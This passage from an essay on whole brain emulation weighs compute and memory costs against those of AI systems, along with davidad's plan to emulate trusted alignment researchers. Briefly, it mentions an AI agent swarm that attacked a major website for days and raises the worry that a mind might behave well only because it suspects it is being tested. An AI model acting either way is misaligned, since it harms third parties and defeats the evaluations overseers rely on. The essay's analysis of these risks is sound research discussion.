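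An emulation would have to shrink by a factor of 1,250 to 2,500 to need no more processors than one instance of a current model. The main hope for savings on that scale is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does. djbinder thinks the smaller network could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less sure it could reproduce how the person's beliefs and memories develop over months.

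The training data would come from running the full emulation, perhaps for years of subjective time. One subjective year, run around the clock, would cost $70 million to $350 million at the memo's prices. The owners could spread that cost over thousands of cheap copies, so it would not be a serious obstacle. It is less clear whether the copies would still be the same chemist. A network that had learned only to give her answers would be a simulation, and like the language model trained on a diary, it might make up whatever its training had left out.

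Even a perfect distillation might only match AI systems. Evolution had to build brains out of slow and fragile parts, and much of a brain's work has nothing to do with chemistry. A copy that reproduces the way a person thinks keeps some of that waste, while engineers designing an AI system can leave it out. djbinder concludes that emulations will probably never compete on cost for ordinary thinking. That seems right if AI keeps improving, but "never" is a strong word when emulations don't exist yet and AI changes every few months.

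### If AI stayed bad at some kinds of research

AI systems may one day run most of a laboratory and still be poor at, say, choosing which problems are worth a decade of work. The laboratory could give that job to biological researchers rather than emulated ones, since biological researchers cost $200 an hour and would have the same AI systems to help them. An emulation would be worth $8,000 an hour or more only if suitable people were very scarce or the work was so urgent that thinking at 5× real time justified the price. An emulated mathematician whose methods nobody else has mastered might be worth that much, but an emulated battery chemist who was merely good would not.

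The gap in AI's abilities would also have to last. djbinder argues that AI is unlikely to stall at roughly the point where it becomes good enough to help build emulations, though it could improve unevenly for a long time. Emulations would arrive a year or more after that point and would then have to work for years to repay the cost of making them. If AI closed the gap in eighteen months, they would have little left to do.

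Emulations could still be useful in research as experimental models even if AI systems were better at thinking. Schons values brain models mainly because they keep the biological realism of a brain, yet scientists can manipulate them like any computer program. For someone studying epilepsy, an AI system that reasons very well about seizures does not replace a working model of the tissue where they happen. Such a model would not have to copy a particular person's brain, or even a whole human brain.

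## The view that emulations are worth their cost where a trusted human is needed

Some people could accept every price in the last section and still want emulations of a few particular people to do work that nobody would trust to an AI. They usually have in mind AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An AI might do this work cheaply, but it would be studying whether AIs like itself can be trusted.

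### Running safety researchers faster

The best-known proposal comes from David Dalrymple, usually called davidad, who was at Oxford University when he presented it to about thirty researchers in May 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the gathering. Later that year he discussed the proposal in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, who writes as jacobjacob.

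People who fear AI usually want either to slow it down or to make alignment researchers more productive. As jacobjacob explains it, davidad's plan would emulate the researchers and run them faster without otherwise changing them. OpenAI was planning at the time to build an automated alignment researcher, and an emulation would do the same job but would have started out as a human being.

davidad hoped for a human emulation before 2040 if money were unlimited. Most of the money would go on microscopes, and the dialogue contains his estimate of how many:

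1. The brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling the tissue elevenfold in each direction makes that 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Imaging with X-rays from a particle accelerator might bring this down to $3 billion, but X-rays can tell apart only a few kinds of molecular label. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder assumes much faster optics and arrives at about $4 billion. (The workshop gave its three winning projects $6,000 between them.)

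All these figures are for one brain. At davidad's original rate, scanning a second brain would take every microscope another ten years. A few dozen emulated researchers would therefore probably be copies of one or two people, unless scanning became as fast as djbinder expects.

### What the trust is worth

The case for paying so much starts with the idea that an emulation would have human values, in Foresight Institute's words, "simply by being based directly on human brains". Developers of an AI system have to train good values into it and then find out whether the training worked. The person copied would also have a track record. Colleagues may have watched her for thirty years and know whether she admits mistakes, while few AI models stay in use for even three years.

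Price matters less where a trusted human is needed. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulations employed as workers must cost no more than AI, including scanning and running costs. But he allowed that a few expensive emulations might be justified if they ensured that AI behaved as people wanted, because AI could then do the rest of the work.

Suppose 36 emulations run at 5× real time for 5,000 clock hours a year. Each does 12.5 working years of thinking in that year, so together they do as much thinking as 450 researchers. At djbinder's price of $40,000 per clock hour, they would cost $7.2 billion a year. At $200 an hour, 450 biological researchers would cost $180 million.

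Trust explains why a laboratory might prefer a human or an emulation to an AI, but not why it would pay forty times as much for the emulation, since the biological original is at least as trustworthy. The extra money buys speed and more hours from people who are hard to find. That is worth having if there is a deadline, each step of the work depends on the one before, and very few people can do it. djbinder's cost objection succeeds where 450 good researchers could divide the work among themselves.

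Trust matters only for answers that are hard to check. If a computer can verify a proof, it makes no difference who wrote it. Emulations would be most useful for questions such as whether a new AI system is safe to release, where a dishonest answer could look like an honest one.

Others have extended Karnofsky's picture of digital people into a broader argument that they would make AI safer. They argue that a society with many digital people could have a person check an AI's decisions at high speed, would have less reason to build AI, and would be used to policing large computers. These benefits depend on emulations being cheap, numerous and available early, so they do little to justify a few expensive ones. Such a society would also grow faster and own more computers, which could make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

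An AI that people could trust would remove the reason for paying extra for an emulation, and davidad now thinks such an AI is likely. According to *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from around 70 percent to under 5. davidad thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, that heavy training on automatically marked tasks makes them bad, and that market pressure will lead developers to favour the first method. Mowshowitz replies that models trained on principles have already behaved badly, and that not every developer will adopt the better method. He also discusses a swarm of AI agents that spent days attacking a major website without checking whether this made sense. Such episodes support using a trusted human, but they do not show that the human has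 to be an emulation.

### Whether the copy would keep the original's character

davidad's plan relies on an argument about which parts of the brain a modeller can ignore. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still, which leaves chemicals no time to drift further than the tiny gap between two cells. The rest of the fast work must be electrical, so it happens at the cell's outer membrane. But membranes contain many kinds of protein, and davidad suspects that dozens of them affect the signals differently. He also thinks that much of what a person remembers is stored in how many receptors of each kind sit at each connection. In the dialogue he put the chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70 percent.

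A reader objected that this reasoning covers reactions that take three seconds, while the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may need lasting changes in the brain. davidad replied that he expected emulations made by any process he knew of to be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if hard problems can be split into pieces small enough for someone who remembers nothing else, but he was very unsure of that. He also didn't think emulation would save the world even if it included learning, which was one reason he had stopped pursuing it.

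Even if engineers get the emulation to learn, its character might still change, because learning and mood are sensitive to small chemical differences. djbinder points out that common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, that benzodiazepines impair memory, and that a change to one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The brain's fast signals seem less sensitive, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably talk sensibly while its judgement moved away from the original's. At worst, djbinder writes, it would be "effectively drunk or insane".

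Supporters of emulation sometimes reply that it is close to all-or-nothing, so a copy that works at all will have roughly the right motives. djbinder's examples count against this, because a drunk person can still function to some degree without having their usual motives.

Sandberg's better reply is that people know roughly how human minds go wrong and can often see the signs. Experimenters could also check whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as they would in a living brain. And unlike a biological researcher, an emulation leaves behind a saved copy from its first day. If that copy and the one that has worked for a year disagree about whether an AI is safe, their colleagues can investigate whether the working copy has learned something or gone wrong. The comparison would not reveal a fault that was there from the start, so the team would also need people who knew the original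 person well.

The argument from copying gets weaker whenever engineers use machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure. As a shortcut, jacobjacob suggested training a large network to predict a brain's activity directly. Thiergart and davidad both worried that such a network might match a person in familiar situations but behave differently in new ones. Engineers can easily train a network to be useful, but making it useful for the same reasons as a particular person is much harder.

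Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. She would wake inside a computer, knowing that the scan had killed her original. Everyone she loved would seem to speak at a fifth of normal speed, and she might believe that humanity's survival depended on her work. Thirty years of good conduct in an ordinary life would be weak evidence of how she would handle that. djbinder adds that people can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside any human, and have tested such models far more. An emulation's neurons would be just as open to inspection, but researchers would have to invent methods for interpreting them. Operators could also test her in staged emergencies, but once she knew about the tests, she might behave well only because she suspected another one.

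Volunteers would have to be trusted, capable of the research, and willing to die for an uncertain result. One reader of the dialogue expected mostly fanatics to volunteer, while others pointed to astronauts and people with terminal illnesses. davidad would be among the first to volunteer, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

### Whether a hundred years of thinking would be enough

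Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented under the dialogue that faster alignment researchers would not lead to victory. He guessed that a community of them, given a hundred years but no improvement to their minds, would choose a plausible but wrong answer and kill everyone at the end.

With 12.5 working years of thinking per clock year, emulations would get through that century in eight years. Yudkowsky objects that speed would only bring the wrong answer sooner. This is a serious problem for this view because trust protects against lies but not honest mistakes. A trusted researcher is best suited to questions nobody else can check, where her mistakes would also go unnoticed. Her record is not much help either, since nobody has solved the alignment problem, so nobody has a record of recognizing the solution. Copies of one person would probably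 also share her blind spots.

Another reader thought that a century would be enough if the problem can be solved at all, and others asked whether a carefully chosen group would do better than the current field. There is little evidence either way. A laboratory could at least give each proposed answer to people who wanted to find flaws in it, but they would have to keep up with the emulations.

Yudkowsky hopes that engineers would upgrade the emulations' intelligence, which he expects to be difficult but possible. Upgrades could make the emulations less likely to be wrong, but they would also remove much of the trust that justified the cost. If a common antidepressant can change how someone handles emotion, a large increase in intelligence could change far more, and the person's thirty-year record would no longer be a good guide to how the emulation would behave. djbinder thinks the effects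 of such changes would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose design people control. The memo also points out that upgrading would work as a strategy only if everyone held back from improving ordinary AI in the meantime.

### Whether the research would speed up AI first

To emulate a person, a project would first need accurate models of single neurons, then of patches of cortex, then of whole animals. Critics who think the research does net harm point out that other people could use each of these models before a human emulation is finished. A company that wants a powerful AI could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times over and train it on whatever is profitable, because it doesn't need the model to be a particular person. The Foresight Institute report acknowledges the danger and makes the whole strategy conditional on faster emulation work not introducing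 other risks.

A project with hundreds of thousands of microscopes would be hard to keep secret. One participant in the dialogue imagined them spread over 10 to 100 sites in several regions. The project could leave out the rules of learning and copy only the fast electrical signals, but the critics reply that the resulting person could think for only a minute and would be about as useful as existing language models.

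The main answer to the critics is djbinder's one-day estimate. The critics can reply that little has spread from neuroscience to AI because scientists have understood so little, and that a project close to success would be different. The estimate is also for $100 million of research, far less than davidad's programme. A crude scaling to $120 billion turns one day into more than three years, which would be a serious loss for a plan meant to finish before AI arrives.

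Defenders of brain mapping say that a wiring diagram records what an animal knows at one moment but reveals little about how it learns. They think a map would be most useful for understanding the small, varied regions behind drives such as loneliness and compassion, and that this understanding might help make AI safe. This is a good argument for mapping brains but a weaker one for emulating researchers, because that also requires knowing the learning rules.

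Another reply is that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain science. That makes the harm look small, but it also means emulations would probably not be ready in time. If governments halted AI development, researchers would have more time to develop emulations, but that work would become one of the few remaining ways to discover new AI methods. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when emulated safety researchers would be most useful.

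### When a few dozen would matter

Because emulations would probably arrive after human-level AI, a few dozen of them would need a halt in AI development that lasted while they were built and for several years while they worked. They would also need a problem that can be solved mainly by thinking. If an experiment requires training an AI model for a month, it still takes a month when the researcher is an emulation, and an emulation running at 5× real time would experience that wait as five months.

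Other people would have to act on what the emulations found. After five years, each emulation would have done more than sixty years of thinking, and outsiders might have only weeks to judge the conclusions. The reputations of the people who were emulated could help. djbinder doubts that emulations would add much, because biological people with good AI tools could oversee AI more cheaply and with about as much public acceptance. Developers with a lot of money at stake might also ignore an unwelcome answer, whoever gave it.

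djbinder puts rough numbers on the whole chain. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that copies of trusted people would offer safety that nothing cheaper could, and a 10 percent chance that governments could agree on a halt if so. It then assumes, generously, that having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would raise the chance of having them in time by perhaps 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying these together gives

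**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.000003**

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who put each of the first two chances at one half would get 75 in a million. Even three in a million could be good value for $100 million by the standards of ordinary public safety spending, if the catastrophe is one that kills everybody. djbinder is asking for more than that, because the money could go to other ways of reducing the same risk. By that standard, the memo finds that a first $10 million might be worth spending, but that $1 billion would not be.

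## How much computation one emulated mind needs

djbinder's cost estimates all start from the figure of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation in real time. If the true number were ten, an emulated chemist would be cheaper to employ than a living one, and if it were ten million, no laboratory would ever run her. Published estimates of what a human brain model needs cover a wider range than that.

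### Why the estimates differ so much

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for emulating one brain. Such estimates multiply the number of parts in a brain by the operations each part needs per second, but it is difficult to decide which parts to count. A model could simulate the average activity of each small patch of tissue, every neuron, or every protein. Each finer level has more parts, and they often change faster.

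Nobody knows which level of detail is fine enough. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes the level modellers are looking for as the coarsest one at which adding detail would not make the model more faithful. To forecast when emulation might arrive, he drew the level at random from a distribution with a spread of one level, centred on detailed electrophysiology because a workshop of experts had leaned that way. In the 2008 estimates, moving one level up or down from there changes the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

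| What the computer keeps track of | Source of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular, as long as the program can do what a brain does | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ (range 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁵ |
| When each neuron fires, and each connection | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ |
| The same, with connections whose effect rises and fades | Zanichelli and colleagues, simple scenario | at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
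| Voltage in five parts of each neuron, and connections that tire and recover | Zanichelli and colleagues, detailed scenario | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Voltage in very many parts of each neuron (electrophysiology) | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁶ |
| The states of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10²⁷ |
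| Where in the cell those complexes are | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10³⁰ |

The first row, unlike the others, estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for this estimate. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. But a program can match a person's abilities without copying that person. Hanson's 1994 assumption of 10¹⁵ instructions per second, which made emulations look so cheap, fits only the first two rows of the table. The model in the second row averages over groups of neurons, so it would probably lose most of what an individual chemist knows.

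FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure of the hardware an emulation needs. One reader of Carlsmith's report pointed out that emulating a hamster-sized brain at a thousand times its natural speed would take about as many operations per second as emulating a human brain in real time. The two would need very different computers, because the human brain would take about a thousand times as much memory.

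### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two scenarios that span much of the range of detail in today's models. The simple one uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons of the fruit fly model. In the detailed one, each neuron has five connected compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the sodium and potassium currents through a cell's membrane. The synapses, where one neuron signals to another, follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each spike uses up some of a synapse's resources, which then recover.

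A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The computer updates each of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. In the detailed scenario, an update takes about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse:

**neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

**synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s**

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 98 percent of it for synapses. The minimum for the simple scenario is 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is what 170 trillion synapses would need if each took only one operation per update.

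Because brain models are full of scattered, irregular connections, djbinder assumes they would have to use an H100 chip's ordinary circuits, which manage 67 trillion operations per second at full precision. At that speed, the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for one mind would take about 209,000 H100s. Dividing instead by the 10¹⁵ operations per second of the chip's AI circuits gives 14,000, which is far too optimistic because those circuits reach that speed only when multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, as AI models do. With the ordinary circuits, the first 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as a yardstick, have about half the speed one mind needs, compared with seven times if one counts the AI circuits.

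Sandberg's central guess is that emulation would require detailed electrophysiology, which would take much more computation. At 10²² FLOP/s, one mind would need about 150 million H100s, but djbinder expects the whole world to have only about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

The true requirement could be higher than in the detailed scenario, which leaves out the brain's supporting cells and the chemicals that change how whole regions respond. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. With 500 compartments, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice the detailed scenario's total. None of these totals includes the computation needed to fit the model to data before it runs, for which no reliable general estimate exists.

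### What learning adds

Neither scenario includes lasting plasticity, so an emulated chemist running on either would form no lasting memories and would not get better at her work. She might hold a thought for as long as her neurons kept it active, and temporary changes in the strength of her synapses could preserve a trace of it for a few seconds more. That isn't enough for a research project that lasts months. She could keep a notebook, but she would forget the early pages before she finished reading it.

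The best-known rule for lasting change in synapses is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the opposite order. Simulating this takes very little computation, because the computer has to act only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second and about 100 operations per spike, it adds roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the total.

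But simple timing rules fail when neurons fire in bursts or at high rates. More accurate models track the calcium inside each synapse, which changes continuously. djbinder estimates that updating the calcium level 100 times a second would about double the arithmetic, and 1,000 times a second would multiply it by about five. Whole connections form and disappear over days or weeks, so the computer could update them rarely, with little extra arithmetic. djbinder settles on doubling the arithmetic, which brings the total to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The storage for each synapse also doubles, from 16 bytes to 32, which leaves room for four more numbers.

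These figures assume the plasticity rules written down so far, which may be wrong. Modellers fitted them to experiments that stimulate neurons in a few standard ways, and nobody knows whether they hold for everyday brain activity. In a living synapse, lasting change involves chains of enzymes, gene activation and new proteins, and it depends on sleep, stress and hormones. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, left lasting plasticity out of the largest brain simulation yet because they thought the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain. An emulated mind may need only four extra numbers per synapse to learn as the original did, but it could need forty.

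### Skipping the updates in which nothing happens

A neuron in the human cortex fires only a few times a second, yet the computer in the calculation above updates each of its synapses 10,000 times a second. Well over 99 percent of those updates only record that a quantity has decayed a little further. Between spikes, each quantity in the Tsodyks–Markram model follows a known curve towards its resting value:

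**distance from rest after time t = starting distance × e^(−t/τ)**

where τ is the time constant, as in the equation for the fly's neurons. The computer can therefore leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives and then work out in one step where each quantity has got to. Modellers call this event-driven simulation. djbinder's appendix counts about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000.

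Before counting plasticity, this cuts the synapses' computation by a factor of 800, to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but cuts the total by only a factor of 44. The neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the voltages inside a five-compartment neuron keep changing between spikes and the computer has to keep updating them. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a neuron's targets are scattered across memory, which GPUs handle badly, and many spikes must travel between machines. djbinder allows for a reduction by a factor of 10 to 50, with 25 as the central case.

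The saving also depends on how often the brain's neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues put typical resting rates in human recordings at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, but some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during a task. A chemist's brain is presumably more active at work than a resting patient's. If her neurons averaged 10 spikes a second across the whole brain, and scattered memory tripled the computing resources needed for each synaptic update, the saving would be about 17-fold.

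The appendix then assumes that most numbers are stored at half precision, in 16 bits instead of 32. An H100's ordinary circuits process these numbers twice as fast, at about 130 trillion operations per second. On the central assumptions, a mind that learns needs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead of 3 × 10¹⁹, which takes about 9,200 chips. The appendix gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the gain from half precision twice, once as less arithmetic and again as faster chips. With H100s, the mistake doesn't change the final answer, because memory requires more chips than arithmetic does.

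### Why memory sets the number of chips

An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to keep it in fast memory. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill about 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Half precision would reduce this to about 3.5 petabytes, or 4.5 if the numbers that govern learning need full precision, which they might. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes would take about 44,000 of them, nearly five times as many as the arithmetic needs in the central case.

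Engineers could reduce the computation needed by deleting the weakest synapses, which is called pruning. A few synapses in a brain are very strong and many are weak, so djbinder suggests that removing the weakest 50 to 90 percent might do little harm. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Pruning seems riskier for a mind that has to keep learning, because experience might later have strengthened some of the deleted synapses. The estimate ranges from 10,000 H100-equivalents with aggressive pruning to 40,000 with none.

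Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an example Zanichelli and colleagues give, has 288 gigabytes. The table compares it with the H100. The arithmetic figures count half precision once and use an assumed speed of 130 trillion operations per second, since the Blackwell Ultra's ordinary circuits are not much faster than the H100's.

| Case | Memory needed | H100s to hold it | Blackwell Ultras to hold it | Chips for the arithmetic |
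|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, event-driven saving of 10× | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 12,000 | 23,000 |
| Moderate pruning, saving of 25× | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 7,000 | 9,200 |
| Aggressive pruning, saving of 50× | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 3,500 | 4,600 |

With H100s, memory sets the size of the fleet in every row. With the larger chips, arithmetic does, and the fleet falls to between 4,600 and 23,000. (Pruning would remove some arithmetic too, which the table ignores.)

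Needing half as many chips or fewer doesn't make the emulation a better use of the machines, because the newer chips also do more AI work. By Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell Ultra does about two and a half times as much as an H100. The 9,200 chips in the middle row could therefore do the AI work of about 23,000 H100s, which is close to the starting figure. For choosing between emulations and AI systems, 20,000 H100-equivalents is still a reasonable rough central figure.

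Memory speed could matter as much as memory size. Without the event-driven method, reading every synapse 10,000 times a second would take about 9 million H100s. djbinder concludes that memory speed is no longer a limit with this method, but the appendix's numbers make that less certain. At one spike a second and 64 bytes of traffic per spike, the synapses need 11 petabytes of memory traffic a second. An H100 can move 3 terabytes a second at best, and perhaps 10 to 30 percent of that when the data are scattered. Moving the data would therefore take between 12,000 and 36,000 H100s before pruning, about as many as the memory's size requires.

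Supercomputers' processing speed has grown much faster than their memory, which weakens Sandberg's 2014 assumption that storage would stop being a problem many years before processing did. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which does 42,400 times as many operations per second but has only 540 times as much memory. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would hold one unpruned emulation. If this trend continues, emulations will get cheaper more slowly than raw arithmetic does.

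The need for memory also limits how much a laboratory saves by running a mind slowly. An emulation at a tenth of real time needs a tenth of the arithmetic per second, but just as many chips to store its synapses. Karnofsky's retired copies, who were supposed to cost almost nothing because they ran so slowly, would be cheap only if their operators kept them on disk most of the time and loaded them into memory in turns.

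The memory an emulation needs also depends on the rules of plasticity, which are poorly understood. Each additional full-precision number the rules require per synapse takes up 0.7 petabytes, or another 8,500 H100s. If learning depended on ten more numbers per synapse than djbinder allows for, an unpruned mind would need about 130,000 H100s in all.

### The largest simulations so far

Supercomputers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but only with very simplified neurons and synapses. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several earlier attempts, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe two at or near human scale.

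| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat visual cortex, C2 simulator | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 643 at one spike per second |
| Generic network, K computer | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | 82,944 nodes | about 2,500 |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

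The slowdown in the Fudan run varied with how often the neurons fired, which ranged from 7 to 30 times a second. Its GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 224 terabytes in total. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse, compared with 32 in djbinder's learning emulation before any savings.

Smaller models can be slow too. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of one human hemisphere with only millions of neurons. Simulating ten seconds of activity takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine, which is roughly 90 times slower than real time.

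Feng and colleagues published the largest run in September 2026, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their main results measure how well the work spreads across machines, not its speed against real time. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change. The team placed neurons according to the amount of grey matter in brain scans, and connected regions according to scans of the large fibre tracts. They then compared a normal version of the model with an epileptic one. This is a sensible use for such a model, but it does not contain any person's memories.

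The run also supports the view that arithmetic is seldom the bottleneck. LineShine's nodes can in theory perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second together, and the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 percent. Much of the engineering went into memory and messages. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, but the network reaches full speed only when sending several thousand bytes at a time, so the team bundled messages together. The team also used the time signals take to travel in a brain to send spikes before the receiving neurons needed them. Michael Andregg, who founded a company that builds optical computers, had complained in a talk for Foresight Institute that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication.

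One way Feng and colleagues saved memory shows how far such simulations are from emulating a person. In a test on part of the model, they cut memory use to about a fifth of the usual amount by not storing the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates the same connections from a random seed. This works because the wiring was random within the statistical limits set by the brain scans and never changes. A person's wiring depends on their experiences and keeps changing, so no short seed could reproduce it.

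Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far been limited to far smaller brains. Feng and colleagues summarise a recent run on Japan's Fugaku computer that modelled a whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. The Fugaku run used 145,728 nodes, eight times as many as the LineShine run, though each node was much less powerful.

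Chips designed to imitate neurons might do better than GPUs because they process only spikes. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 75 of these systems, but matching the number of synapses would take more than 1,300. Such chips may also offer little advantage for neurons as complex as those in the detailed scenario, because the voltages of those neurons keep changing between spikes.

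### Whether an emulation could be compressed

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching a brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what djbinder's central case needs after all its savings. If that much is enough, a faithful model of a brain must do a lot of computation that the brain's abilities don't require. Engineers could perhaps remove it, but they would have to keep the emulated chemist's mind intact.

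Recording a chemist's synapses at roughly 100 bits each would take about 2 petabytes. Fitting her emulation on a single H100 would mean storing everything that makes her a good chemist in about 1/27,000 of that space. This is conceivable because brains contain a lot of redundancy, but nobody has measured how much of the 2 petabytes a person could do without.

The simplest way to reduce these requirements is to leave out parts of the brain. The cerebellum seems a good candidate because it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and does a lot to coordinate movement. Removing it would save about 80 percent of the neuron arithmetic but very little memory, because the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses by the best available count, nearly all of the 170 trillion in the calculation.

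Another approach uses equations for the average behaviour of thousands of neurons instead of simulating each one. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* argues that neuroscience will still need such reduced models, however large models of individual spiking neurons become. Reduced models are useful for studying how a drug that acts on one kind of receptor changes activity across the brain. They are much less suitable for copying a researcher, because two chemists whose neurons behave similarly on average could know quite different things.

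The remaining option is distillation, in which engineers could train a smaller network on what the emulated person says and does. But speech carries only a few tens of bits per second. Talking nonstop at 40 bits per second, she would need 13 million years to utter as many bits as her synapses contain. If only a thousandth of those bits mattered, she would still need 13,000 years. The engineers would do much better to record activity inside the emulation, where tens of billions of neurons fire every second, and train a replacement for one region at a time.

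Each replacement would also have to learn as the original region does. Engineers can fairly easily check whether a small network gives the same output as the region for the same input today. To check whether a year's work in the laboratory would change both in the same way, they would need long records of the full emulation learning. The full emulation would need correct rules of plasticity to produce those records, so compression would not remove the need to find the missing rules.

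Shrinking a region is more likely to work if it has finished most of its learning, as those for early vision have, than if it stores new memories. This limits the total reduction in computation. Suppose engineers shrink regions holding 90 percent of the synapses by a factor of 1,000 but must keep the other 10 percent at full size. The number of H100s needed then falls from 20,000 to about 2,000.

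A tenfold saving of this kind seems possible, though nobody has demonstrated it. A thousandfold saving would require a small network that also took over the chemist's learning and memory, and the result might be better described as an AI system trained to resemble her. Even with the tenfold saving, running her would take as much hardware as running 125 to 250 instances of a frontier AI model of 2026.

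## What an hour of emulated research would cost, and how fast it could run

Pricing an emulation takes one line of arithmetic:

**price of a subjective hour = processors × rent per processor-hour ÷ speed**

By djbinder's figures, an emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each and runs at 5× real time, so it costs $40,000 per clock hour and $8,000 per subjective hour. The hourly price could be off by a factor of two and the speed by a factor of five, but the number of processors matters more, because the highest estimate is more than a hundred million times the lowest. The table gives the cost of minds of several sizes, running in real time at $2 per processor-hour.

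| Processors per mind | What would have to be true | One subjective hour | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carlsmith's estimate for matching a brain's abilities is also enough to copy a person | $2 | $4,000 |
| 2,000 | Engineers shrink djbinder's emulation tenfold | $4,000 | $8 million |
| 20,000 | djbinder's central case is right | $40,000 | $80 million |
| 209,000 | The computer has to update every synapse 10,000 times a second, counting arithmetic only | $418,000 | $836 million |
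| 150 million | Sandberg's central guess about the level of detail is right | $300 million | $600 billion |

In the top row, a laboratory would employ living chemists mainly for work that needs hands. Running the copy at 5× would not make her work cheaper, because running her in real time already uses all of one processor, and running her five times as fast would take five. In the bottom row, nobody could afford to run her even for an afternoon. Rents and speeds could change a laboratory's decision mostly in the rows between.

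### What the processors rent for

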